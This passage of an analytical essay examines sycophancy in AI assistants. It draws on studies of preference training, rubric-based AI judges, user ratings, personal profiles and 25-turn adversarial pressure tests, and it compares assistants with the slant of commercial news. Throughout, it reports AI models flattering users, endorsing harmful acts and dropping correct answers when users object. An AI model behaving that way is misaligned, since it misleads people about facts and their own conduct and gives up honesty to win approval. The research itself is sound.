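The claim that people reward flattery is therefore too broad. It is false for the raters in Community Alignment, and elsewhere much of the apparent flattery is fair agreement. The evidence supports only that some groups of raters slightly favour unwarranted agreement, more in some kinds of conversation than in others. That slight preference is enough to produce sycophancy if training optimises strongly for approval and no other reward counteracts it. The argument from commercial media doesn't depend on a stronger preference, since a newspaper can drift towards its readers' beliefs even if most of them would accept an honest report.

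### When an AI judge supplies the approval

An AI judge follows a rubric, or list of grading criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics could reward sycophancy by accident.

The researchers started with about 3,600 values that an earlier study had catalogued in real conversations with an AI model. They picked 20 that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded models that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

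Each of these rubrics had a counterpart that favoured the opposite of its value. The team trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under all 40 rubrics. The copies trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of test cases on average, compared with 36.93 percent for those trained on its opposite. The gap of 2.95 percentage points was modest, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew with training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

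A copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89 percent. The values therefore added only about two points, and the rest of the gap came from the opposing rubrics, which reduced sycophancy. The researchers had also chosen the values to produce an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a rubric can cause sycophancy in this way, but it gives little indication of how often developers' real rubrics do. Adding a profile of the user to the prompt had a larger effect, of about seven points.

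No audience took part in this training, so a closer media parallel than ratings would be an editor's memo telling reporters to be supportive of their readers. The memo would reflect the editor's idea of what readers deserve, and reporters might slant their stories to follow it even if readers would have been happy with blunter ones.

### Agreement that nobody voted for

A model may also be sycophantic before preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it validates people too readily when they ask for personal advice.

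After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Tülu 3's score for personal advice, for example, was 47.5 percent after pretraining, 74.5 percent after fine-tuning and 73.7 percent after preference training.

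Some of the tendency to agree comes from pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the models gave up correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78 percent of cases. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of an earlier OLMo model that began to favor answers suggested by the user within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. People agree with one another often enough in ordinary writing for a model to learn the pattern.

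Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data are probably more to blame for sycophancy than users' preferences. Their results are strong evidence that sycophancy doesn't require training on approval, but weaker evidence about what human approval does, because at least two of the three models had hardly any of it in their preference training.

The preference data for OLMo 3 came mainly from other AI models (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer came from a much smaller model in the same family, on the assumption that the large model's answer would be better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers in most of the other pairs. AI models also ranked the answers for Tülu 3.

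Blank and colleagues found a much larger change in OLMo 3 than Yang's team did. They gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent of the time afterwards. On the similar benchmark that Yang's team used, with questions about mathematics and medicine, the rise was only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. The measured effect of a training stage evidently depends heavily on the questions and on how the user objects.

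Nothing in the training data would obviously teach a model to give in. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one exchange, and only 11 of roughly 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the user typically had a fair point, and both answers complied. Another search of the same data, described in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), used AI judges and measurements of the model's internal activity and also found very little sign of sycophancy.

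The cause seems to be a difference between the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the other, a smaller model from the same family. OLMo 3's training method, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. The model therefore learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers, including traces of habits too faint to show in any single answer. When the team swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, the trained model gave in only 0.6 percent of the time.

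They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The more the preferred writer gave in relative to the rejected one, the more the trained model gave in, and the ratio between the two writers explained about three-quarters of the variation. Training a model only to imitate the preferred answers had less than half the effect of training it on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Shapira and colleagues describe this kind of amplification, but here the preference was for a better model, and agreement was a side effect.

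Commercial assistants could acquire sycophancy in the same way, since larger models often write better answers and also tend to give in to users more. If so, a developer could remove every flattering answer from the training data and still end up with a sycophantic model. Blank and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that seemed most responsible, but found that this did little unless they discarded much of the data.

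Human approval might still be involved indirectly. OpenAI's fine-tuning examples include answers by existing models, which may have learned to please human raters. Similarly, a newspaper could become slanted without consulting its readers if it trained its reporters on back issues of a rival that had slanted its coverage to please readers. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model, one on answers from models trained on human preferences and one on answers from models without that training. They could then compare how often each copy gives in to users.

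## Whether users want to be flattered

If people favour agreeable answers, a developer can say that an agreeable assistant gives them what they want. Broadcasters have long defended their programmes the same way. Mark Fowler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission for most of the 1980s, argued in 1982 that what interests the public defines the public interest, so regulators should let viewers' choices determine programming.

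The defence has three premises.

1. Choices reveal preferences. People who pick the agreeable answer like it better.
2. Preferences track interests. People usually know what is good for them, and know it better than a company does.
3. Overriding people's preferences for their own good is paternalism, which treats adults like children.

Newton Minow, who held Fowler's job twenty years earlier, attacked the first premise in a 1961 speech to broadcasters. He said a rating shows how many people watched a programme, but not how they would have received a better one. He also joked that children whose parents followed the ratings would live on ice cream and school holidays. The comparison with children is a fair objection to the second premise, but a defender can answer with the third, since most viewers are not children.

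### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often assistants side with users, how this affects users and whether they like it. They collected 11 models' answers to 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as putting a supervisor's signature on a piece of work. Forum readers had voted against the poster in all 2,000 disputes, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47 percent.

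The best-known result is that the models affirmed people's actions "49% more often than humans". The gap is in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents it as a ratio. On the everyday questions, humans endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time, while the models averaged about 87 percent, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. Individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the humans, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The figure of 49 matches the average of the gaps for the three sets, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

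The gap is less sweeping than it looks. The percentages count only answers that took a clear position, which the typical model did on just 885 of the 3,027 everyday questions. In the disputes, the human rate was zero because the researchers picked cases that the poster lost, although some readers presumably took the poster's side. The human answers to everyday questions in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint were top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists' advice, which may be blunter than what a friend would say. Still, a model that backs the poster in half of these disputes gives many people an answer that most outsiders would reject.

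Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves on the losing side of a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like in one experiment, and whether it was attributed to a person or an AI in the other. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own in eight rounds of live chat with one of two versions of an assistant, only one of which took people's side about as often as leading commercial models do.

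The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
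| Trust in the source's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the source's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Three-quarters apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, but only half did after a sycophantic one. Neither a machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect.

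These results support the first premise and count against the second, because people preferred the reply that left them with the less accurate view of their own conduct. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, and the researchers did not track whether participants returned. They also compared flattery only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The preference may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. This might explain why participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, who compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a standard one, did not prefer the more sycophantic one.

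The charge of paternalism is also weaker here than defenders of flattery assume, because a quarrel involves someone else. A man who decides not to apologise to a friend may feel better while the friend is worse off. An assistant that encourages him to apologise for the friend's sake isn't overriding his preferences for his own good.

### Enjoyment and effort

A critical conversation can be unpleasant but useful. In an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model without special instructions. Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), an article on the Korean blog Prism Agenda, describes the results. People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more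 and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

A person can want a conversation to be both enjoyable and useful, and her decision to return doesn't show how she weighs the two. Developers who train on enjoyment will favour the validating chatbot, while those who train on what people say they learned will favour the challenging one. Neither measure shows which chatbot gave better help. People may write more only because they are defending themselves, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone handled the relationship better afterwards.

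The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that people who ask a standard assistant for relationship advice already get a lot of validation. Political conversations may be different. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed gun control with versions of GPT-4o. A version instructed to validate them made their attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, and a version instructed to disagree made them less extreme by 2.28 points. The standard version had no significant effect.

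### Three weeks of agreement

Flattery might please people at first but less over time. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group with no chatbot. They asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations about personal matters, and chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

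People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than the neutral group did by theirs, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also found it more helpful and felt better after using it. On a seven-point scale, they felt 0.13 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

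People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions slightly lower than the neutral group did, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with others as before and became no less humble about their opinions. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, it weakens the second premise, but users could easily miss the effect because someone who finds her friends slightly less satisfying has little reason to blame a chatbot she enjoys.

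A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot may change what people expect from their friends. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making themselves understood would take slightly more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

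Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

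This is the most direct evidence for the first premise, since people had tried the alternatives. It also illustrates Minow's complaint well. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a model remove validating language from its answers, and the challenging one looked for flaws in people's reasoning. No chatbot was designed to show that it understood someone's feelings and then disagree with their plan. People who mainly wanted to feel understood might have preferred that. And if a company had to give everyone the most popular of the three, 45 percent would get a style they hadn't chosen.

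### People who notice

Some users complain loudly about flattery, as they did after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and read a selection closely.

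Many users found the compliments at the start of answers merely irritating, but others stopped trusting the assistant's judgement and began to test it. A start-up founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas and got approval for all of them. Some people pretended to be someone else, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. One person had gained confidence in a project from ChatGPT's praise, then lost all motivation to continue after deciding that the praise was meaningless.

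Users also found ways around the flattery. They told the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning, skipped over the compliments or switched to another company's product. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether a banana had caused an allergic reaction, so that the question wouldn't reveal which answer the user expected. These users evidently don't want flattery, but their thumbs-up ratings may not show it, because they can approve of a useful answer while ignoring the praise.

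Noshin and colleagues used lists of emotional words to estimate how common each reaction was. About 9.5 percent of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 10 percent positive ones. Word lists measure emotion crudely, and people who post about ChatGPT's personality are not typical users, so these figures can't show which reaction is more common among the public. They do suggest that a company will annoy many people whether or not its assistant flatters users.

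The favourable comments often came from people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. One mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek help. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Their protest is evidence that they preferred GPT-4o, but it doesn't show which of its qualities they valued. They may have missed its warmth, familiarity or writing style, all of which it could have kept without approving of bad plans. Similarly, television viewers who protest when a network cancels a series don't necessarily like everything in it.

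Users' complaints are not a reliable guide to how sycophantic a model is. One person in the Reddit discussions remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and said the model had become too agreeable after May, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version for excessive flattery.

### Three reasons to prefer an agreeable answer

People might favour a flattering answer because they enjoy praise, even when they know they haven't earned it. They might instead want the truth but treat agreement as a sign that the assistant is competent, as readers do in the reputation model of news. Or they might want the truth and fail to notice that the answer is flattery. That would explain why they don't mark the answer down, but they would prefer it only if something else about it attracted them, such as a pleasant tone.

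The defence that flattery gives users what they want holds only if users choose flattering answers mainly because they want to be flattered. If they choose those answers because they mistakenly believe they are accurate, a company that supplies more of them is not giving users what they want.

There is some evidence that users like validation and some that they mistake flattery for objectivity. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot because they felt understood, which fits a taste for validation. So does the user quoted in the title of Caddy (2026), *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, who recognises the flattery and enjoys it anyway. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought the model more objective were more influenced by it. Rathje and colleagues found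 something similar in political conversations. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones biased.

Rathje and colleagues also tested the effects of validation and the selection of facts separately. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme. A chatbot that validated people without offering facts had no more effect on extremity than one that disagreed without offering facts. This suggests that developers could keep much of what people enjoy and still give them balanced information.

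No experiment has tested the three explanations against one another. Researchers could start with a café owner who prefers one assistant's flattering assessment of her business plan to another's frank one, and then change one detail of the case at a time.

| Change | If she has a taste for praise | If she takes agreement as a sign of competence | If she failed to notice the flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
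| Show her that the first assistant called the same plan weak when a reluctant investor asked | She still prefers it | She stops preferring it | She stops preferring it |
| Before she reads the answers, show her that both assistants have been equally accurate in the past | She still prefers it | Her preference shrinks | She still prefers it |
| Repeat the test with an owner who thinks her own plan is weak | The owner prefers praise | The owner prefers criticism | No clear prediction |

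The second change works because once the user knows an assistant's record, she learns little about its competence from its agreement with her. But the record wouldn't help her notice what a particular answer leaves out.

The nearest existing test is Chopra and colleagues' experiment with newspaper readers, who mostly tolerated omissions that favoured their own party, even when they knew about them. People may be less tolerant when the subject is their own savings, since a reader loses very little by being wrong about the minimum wage.

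### Comfort, criticism and a chosen persona

Suppose a woman whose father has just died asks an assistant for comfort and says she doesn't want advice. The defence holds here, since she knows what she needs. But comforting her isn't sycophantic, because nothing she has said needs correcting. The case is harder if she adds that her brother killed their father by trusting the doctors, and that she will never speak to him again. The assistant can then acknowledge her anger without endorsing the accusation or the plan.

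One Reddit user defended ChatGPT's manner by citing the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought therapists should offer "unconditional positive regard". Rogers meant that a therapist should accept the client as a person, which doesn't require agreeing with everything the client believes. Noshin and colleagues think sycophancy may help vulnerable people under professional supervision, but they also found users who had become dependent on it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people feel understood while they used it but no better understood by the people around them, which is another reason for caution about relying on an assistant for comfort.

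If a novelist asks for harsh criticism and then gives it a thumbs-down, her request and her rating conflict. The criticism may have been wrong, or it may have been right and hurt her. A company that trains on her rating lets her reaction override her request. It can't easily defend this as respect for her choices, since she probably gave the request more thought. The company could learn more by asking her again after she has revised the chapter. Her rating may still be fair if the assistant invented faults because she asked for harshness, since that is also telling her what she wants to hear.

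The defence of flattery is strongest when users knowingly choose an agreeable persona. If they want encouragement for their poems, or company during a bad week, a developer who refuses them is being paternalistic. They have also agreed to some exaggeration, much as people do when they ask a friend to cheer them on.

But he has not agreed to every omission the persona might lead to. A subscriber to a conservative newspaper knows its politics without knowing which fact this morning's front page leaves out. The man may have chosen the persona for his poems and forgotten about it by the time he asks whether he can stop taking a medicine. His general scepticism may not protect him. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. He can ignore a warning about the medicine, but if the assistant keeps quiet to stay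 in character, it has decided for him that he would rather not know, which is closer to paternalism than warning him.

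## What changes when the product is a conversation

The man with the encouraging persona can at least ask it what it has left out, which a newspaper subscriber cannot do. Adorno and Horkheimer drew a similar contrast between the telephone and the radio. They wrote that a telephone subscriber could still "play the role of subject", while radio made everyone a listener, sent them all the same programmes and gave them no "machinery of rejoinder". Members of the public got on air only through talent scouts, studio competitions and programmes that professionals controlled.

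An assistant is closer to the telephone than to broadcasting. It usually responds only when asked, and the user can contradict it at once. If one-way transmission caused the faults of the culture industry, assistants should be largely free of them. But Adorno and Horkheimer blamed the economic use of the technology more than the technology itself, so a company could presumably misuse a two-way medium too.

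### Dialogue and broadcasting

In *Dialogue and Dissemination*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Speaking into the Air*, John Durham Peters disputes the assumption, common among critics of the mass media, that conversation is better than broadcasting. He contrasts the teacher Socrates wants in Plato's *Phaedrus*, who fits his words to one pupil, with the sower in Jesus's parable, who scatters the same seed on every kind of ground and leaves the harvest to those who receive it. Peters concludes that "dialogue can be tyrannical and dissemination can be just". The *Phaedrus* supports the first half of this, since much of it concerns when a young man should give in to a suitor, and people seduce each other by personal address.

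Mass media have the advantage that everyone gets the same words. An employer and her employee who read the same report on a wage law can argue about it. If each asks an assistant and gets an account that suits them, they may not realise that they are arguing from different facts.

*Mutually Assured Heteronomy* (Pinchevski, 2022) treats dialogue and dissemination as inseparable, and an AI assistant combines them. A company distributes one model to millions of people, much as a network distributes a programme, but each person uses it in a private exchange.

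Television imitated such an exchange. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how viewers came to feel that they knew the performers, which they called para-social interaction. The viewer experienced a "simulacrum of conversational give and take", but the performer controlled it and the relationship could not develop on both sides. Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, and its definition includes feeling connected to an artificial intelligence.

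Banks (2026) argues in *Ghosting the Machine* that it is a mistake to call people's relationships with chatbots parasocial, because each turn in a conversation depends on the one before, both parties contribute, and many chatbots adapt to their users. One objection is that people only imagine the machine cares about them. Banks replies that people also project inner lives onto their dogs, and nobody calls those relationships parasocial.

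Banks is right about the structure of these conversations, so television describes them poorly. But television's one-sidedness limited how far a performer could flatter anyone. A host could tell viewers that they were wonderful, but he couldn't praise one viewer's poem or take her side against her sister. Taking part in the conversation also doesn't give a user much control over how the company trains the model.

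### What a user can do that a listener cannot

An assistant's user can invite criticism, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models give less unwarranted agreement to users who seem open to it. They sent 14 models messages containing claims that mostly called for some resistance. The models agreed inappropriately in 34.2 percent of cases when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, compared with 16.6 percent for moderately receptive users and 14.0 percent for highly receptive ones. This weakens the precedent for people who want criticism, but does little to weaken it for those who have already made up their minds, who may need criticism more.

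A user can also look for slant directly. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, recommends asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with an obvious bias, and comparing the answers. Sharma and colleagues used much the same method on a larger scale. A newspaper reader can make a similar comparison only if another paper with different readers covers the same story.

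Objecting is less reliable because it works for users who are wrong as well as for those who are right. Radio listeners could not change the news by objecting to it, but users can sometimes change an assistant's correct answer by saying it is mistaken. The ability to talk back may therefore itself produce sycophancy.

The precedent weakens most clearly where users can check the results. If an assistant praises a program that doesn't run, the programmer will soon find out. Developers can also use such checks in training, by rewarding correct mathematical answers or code that passes a test. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about model training, contrasts this approach with RLHF in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). He expects training on checkable answers to reach a limit eventually, but thinks nobody will ever fully solve RLHF, because it deals with qualities that developers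 have to judge.

Even in programming, a test covers only part of what the user needs to know. An assistant's booking software can pass every test even if the café it was written for will never have enough customers to need it. No test can determine who was right in a quarrel between sisters, so the comparison with commercial media fits personal advice better than it fits code.

### When people rate answers about themselves

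A newspaper can please a reader by making his party look good, while an assistant can please him by saying that his novel is good or that his ex-wife was unreasonable. People probably enjoy such personal approval more than news about unemployment, but they also lose more if it is wrong. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, slant depends on how much readers mind contradiction relative to how much they mind slant. A personal subject could increase both, so the formula alone does not show that personal answers will contain more slant.

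The way companies collect ratings may affect whether an assistant becomes sycophantic. A developer can ask the person who wrote a prompt to choose between two answers, or can ask somebody else. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling this choice important and understudied. Schulman conjectured that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and chooses the answer.

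A plausible reason is that the café owner who compares two assessments of her plan is also deciding whether she had a good idea, while a stranger has no stake in that. She may also share the mistake that the better answer corrects. Companies now have many ratings from people like her. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that popular applications often collect preferences from users during everyday use, whereas some of the earliest interfaces existed only to produce training data.

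The available evidence is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preference datasets and found that visitors to Chatbot Arena, who write their own prompts, favoured validation of invalid moral claims far more than the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF did. This fits Schulman's conjecture, but the two groups were about equally inclined towards inappropriate agreement overall, and the datasets also differ in other ways.

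Strangers also make worse judges in some respects. Only the café owner knows what she meant to ask, and a stranger can't tell whether her street is as busy as the flattering answer implies. A fair test would give the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to strangers with the same background information. Researchers could then train one reward model on each set of choices and compare how sycophantic the resulting assistants are.

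### No edition for critics to read

Gentzkow and Shapiro could measure the political language of 433 newspapers because anyone can read a newspaper. Nobody outside the company can do the same with an assistant's answers to its users. Researchers can send the assistant test prompts, but it may answer those differently from how it answers a man who has confided in it for a year.

Developers have a version of this problem too. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Lambert says such an effect is hard to find before a launch because the company would need to invent test users who cover the whole range of normal use, which he considers almost impossible.

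Private answers sometimes become public, as when users mocked the GPT-4o update. Public scrutiny works best on flattery that looks ridiculous to outsiders. A user is unlikely to post a sensible-looking assessment of her café that leaves out the rent, because she doesn't know anything is missing. Since users don't all read the same text, there is more reason to expect slant, particularly by omission.

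### Outrage for groups, praise for individuals

The same difference between public and private may explain why social media came to promote outrage while assistants came to flatter their users. Chris Swan (2026), in *Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals*, argues that outrage holds a group's attention best but repels people in one-on-one conversation. We like someone who tells us we are brilliant, so a company that wants to keep our attention will build a chatbot that flatters us.

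Swan's post presents no data of its own, but the first half of its argument agrees with Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, whose algorithm favoured angry and partisan posts. The second half needs a qualification, because people can also enjoy outrage in private when it is aimed at somebody else. OpenAI said that its withdrawn update fuelled users' anger as well as flattering them. A woman complaining about her sister may talk for longer to an assistant that shares her indignation, though she is unlikely to enjoy an attack on herself.

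Swan also assumes that companies flatter users deliberately, to hold their attention. Lambert, who talked to leading people who train assistants' behaviour at several companies, reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Yet OpenAI relied partly on usage figures when it chose which version of GPT-4o to release. Both accounts could be accurate if retention matters little to the people who shape a model's behaviour but a great deal to those who choose between finished versions.

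### Slant for an audience of one

A newspaper has to print one report for all its readers, but an assistant can give each user a different answer. Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula gives a rough idea of how this might affect accuracy. The calculation below applies their model to a case they did not consider, so it illustrates their assumptions rather than measuring any assistant.

Suppose, as before, that people mind slant and contradiction equally (χ = φ = 1), that the evidence is bad (d = −1), and that beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1. The answer that best suits a user with belief b is halfway between her belief and the evidence:

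n = (b + d)/2.

Its slant is the distance from the evidence:

n − d = (b − d)/2 = (b + 1)/2.

A pessimist whose belief is −1 gets an honest answer, and an optimist whose belief is +1 gets an answer of 0, which has a slant of 1. The measure for comparing arrangements is the average squared slant across people, which gives large distortions more weight. The last column gives the average loss of satisfaction from slant and contradiction together, ignoring price.

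| Arrangement | What the pessimist reads | What the optimist reads | Mean squared slant | Average loss of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper for everyone | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1/4 | 0.83 |
| Tailored answers | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Two partisan newspapers | −1.25 | +0.25 | 13/16 | 1.21 |

Compared with one newspaper for everyone, tailored answers leave people more satisfied but contain more slant on average. A company that measured only approval would see an improvement. Only people with beliefs above 0, who are furthest from the evidence, get more slant, while people with beliefs below 0 get more accurate answers than they did from the newspaper.

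Tailored answers are still much more accurate than the two partisan papers. Rival papers move beyond their most extreme readers to charge more, but an assistant that tailors its answers to each user has no reason to do that. The ranking is the same however bad the news is, since for any value of d the mean squared slant is d²/4 with one newspaper, d²/4 + 1/12 with tailored answers and d²/4 + 9/16 with two partisan papers.

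Readers of the partisan papers, however, can still offset the opposite slants by reading both, a remedy that users of tailored assistants lose. Suppose the optimist consults a second assistant that also knows what she believes. Each user is in effect a market whose readers all share one belief, and Mullainathan and Shleifer found that competitors in such a market print identical reports. The second assistant therefore also answers 0 and leaves out the same bad news. She learns nothing new from it, though the agreement may reassure her.

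A second assistant that slanted its answers less to please the user would help, because she would be left with only the smaller of the two slants. She would also gain something if the assistants left out different facts. The model assumes that both use the same rule for choosing what to omit, but assistants from different companies may use different rules.

She could also disguise her beliefs. If she asked the second assistant a neutral question (b = 0), it would answer −0.5, which would halve the slant. If she posed as an extreme pessimist with a belief of −3, it would answer −2. The two answers would be slanted in opposite directions, so she could recover all the facts, as a reader of both newspapers could. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied pretended to be someone else. But this doesn't work if the assistant remembers who she is, and she has to guess which beliefs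 lie on the opposite side of the evidence from her own.

These results hold only if the assistant has exact information about what each user believes and is trained only to satisfy her. If users want nothing but the truth, or if training also rewards accuracy, the slant will be smaller. The assistant may also be wrong about what a user believes, so it is important to find out how models respond to personal information.

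### What a profile adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular invented person and designed to elicit agreement. They sent every message to the 14 models under 13 conditions. In some, the model first received a one-paragraph profile of that person or of someone else. In others, it also received a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. The conversation was personal, consisted of unrelated questions about mathematics, science and coding, or mixed the two.

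| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Personal or mixed conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then matching personal conversation | +3.53 |

Each message already contained the claim the model had to assess, so the matching profile did more than reveal that opinion. The effect also depended on whose profile it was. We would expect both results if models adjust their answers to the person.

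The personal conversations are harder to explain this way, because they increased agreement even when they came from a different person. Perhaps a long exchange about someone's life leads a model to keep responding sympathetically, whoever asks the next question. Length alone was not responsible, because the equally long technical conversation reduced agreement.

All 14 models agreed more after reading a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer can evidently build an assistant that uses personal information without becoming much more sycophantic. Higher stakes for the user did not reduce the average increase, which was 6.99 points for high-stakes claims and 6.94 for medium-stakes ones.

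A profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could leave profiles out, or summarise them differently, when a question calls for factual correction. Their experiment is good evidence that personal information can cause sycophancy, but it can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers invented the people and designed the messages to elicit sycophancy, and real memories may be sparser and less accurate than the profiles they used.

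### Agreement over many turns

An editor may wait days to learn how readers responded to a story. In a conversation, the assistant bases each answer partly on the user's response to the last one, so a small concession can lead to a larger one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. All three were more likely to give way to a wrong opinion when it was stated over several rounds than in a single round.

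*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. It started with 100 questions that contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A language model played a user convinced of the false claim. After each reply, it wrote a new one-sentence challenge using one of 24 tactics, which included appeals to emotion and to common knowledge. A conversation counted as a collapse only when the assistant asserted the false claim as a general truth.

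On the factual questions, four commercial models collapsed in 25 to 51 percent of conversations within five turns and in 65 to 97 percent within 25. GPT-5.6 Terra did best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. The models collapsed less often on stereotypes, in 0 to 41 percent of conversations after five turns and 20 to 62 percent after 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to reject stereotypes, but that no equivalent training teaches them to defend a fact against a persistent user.

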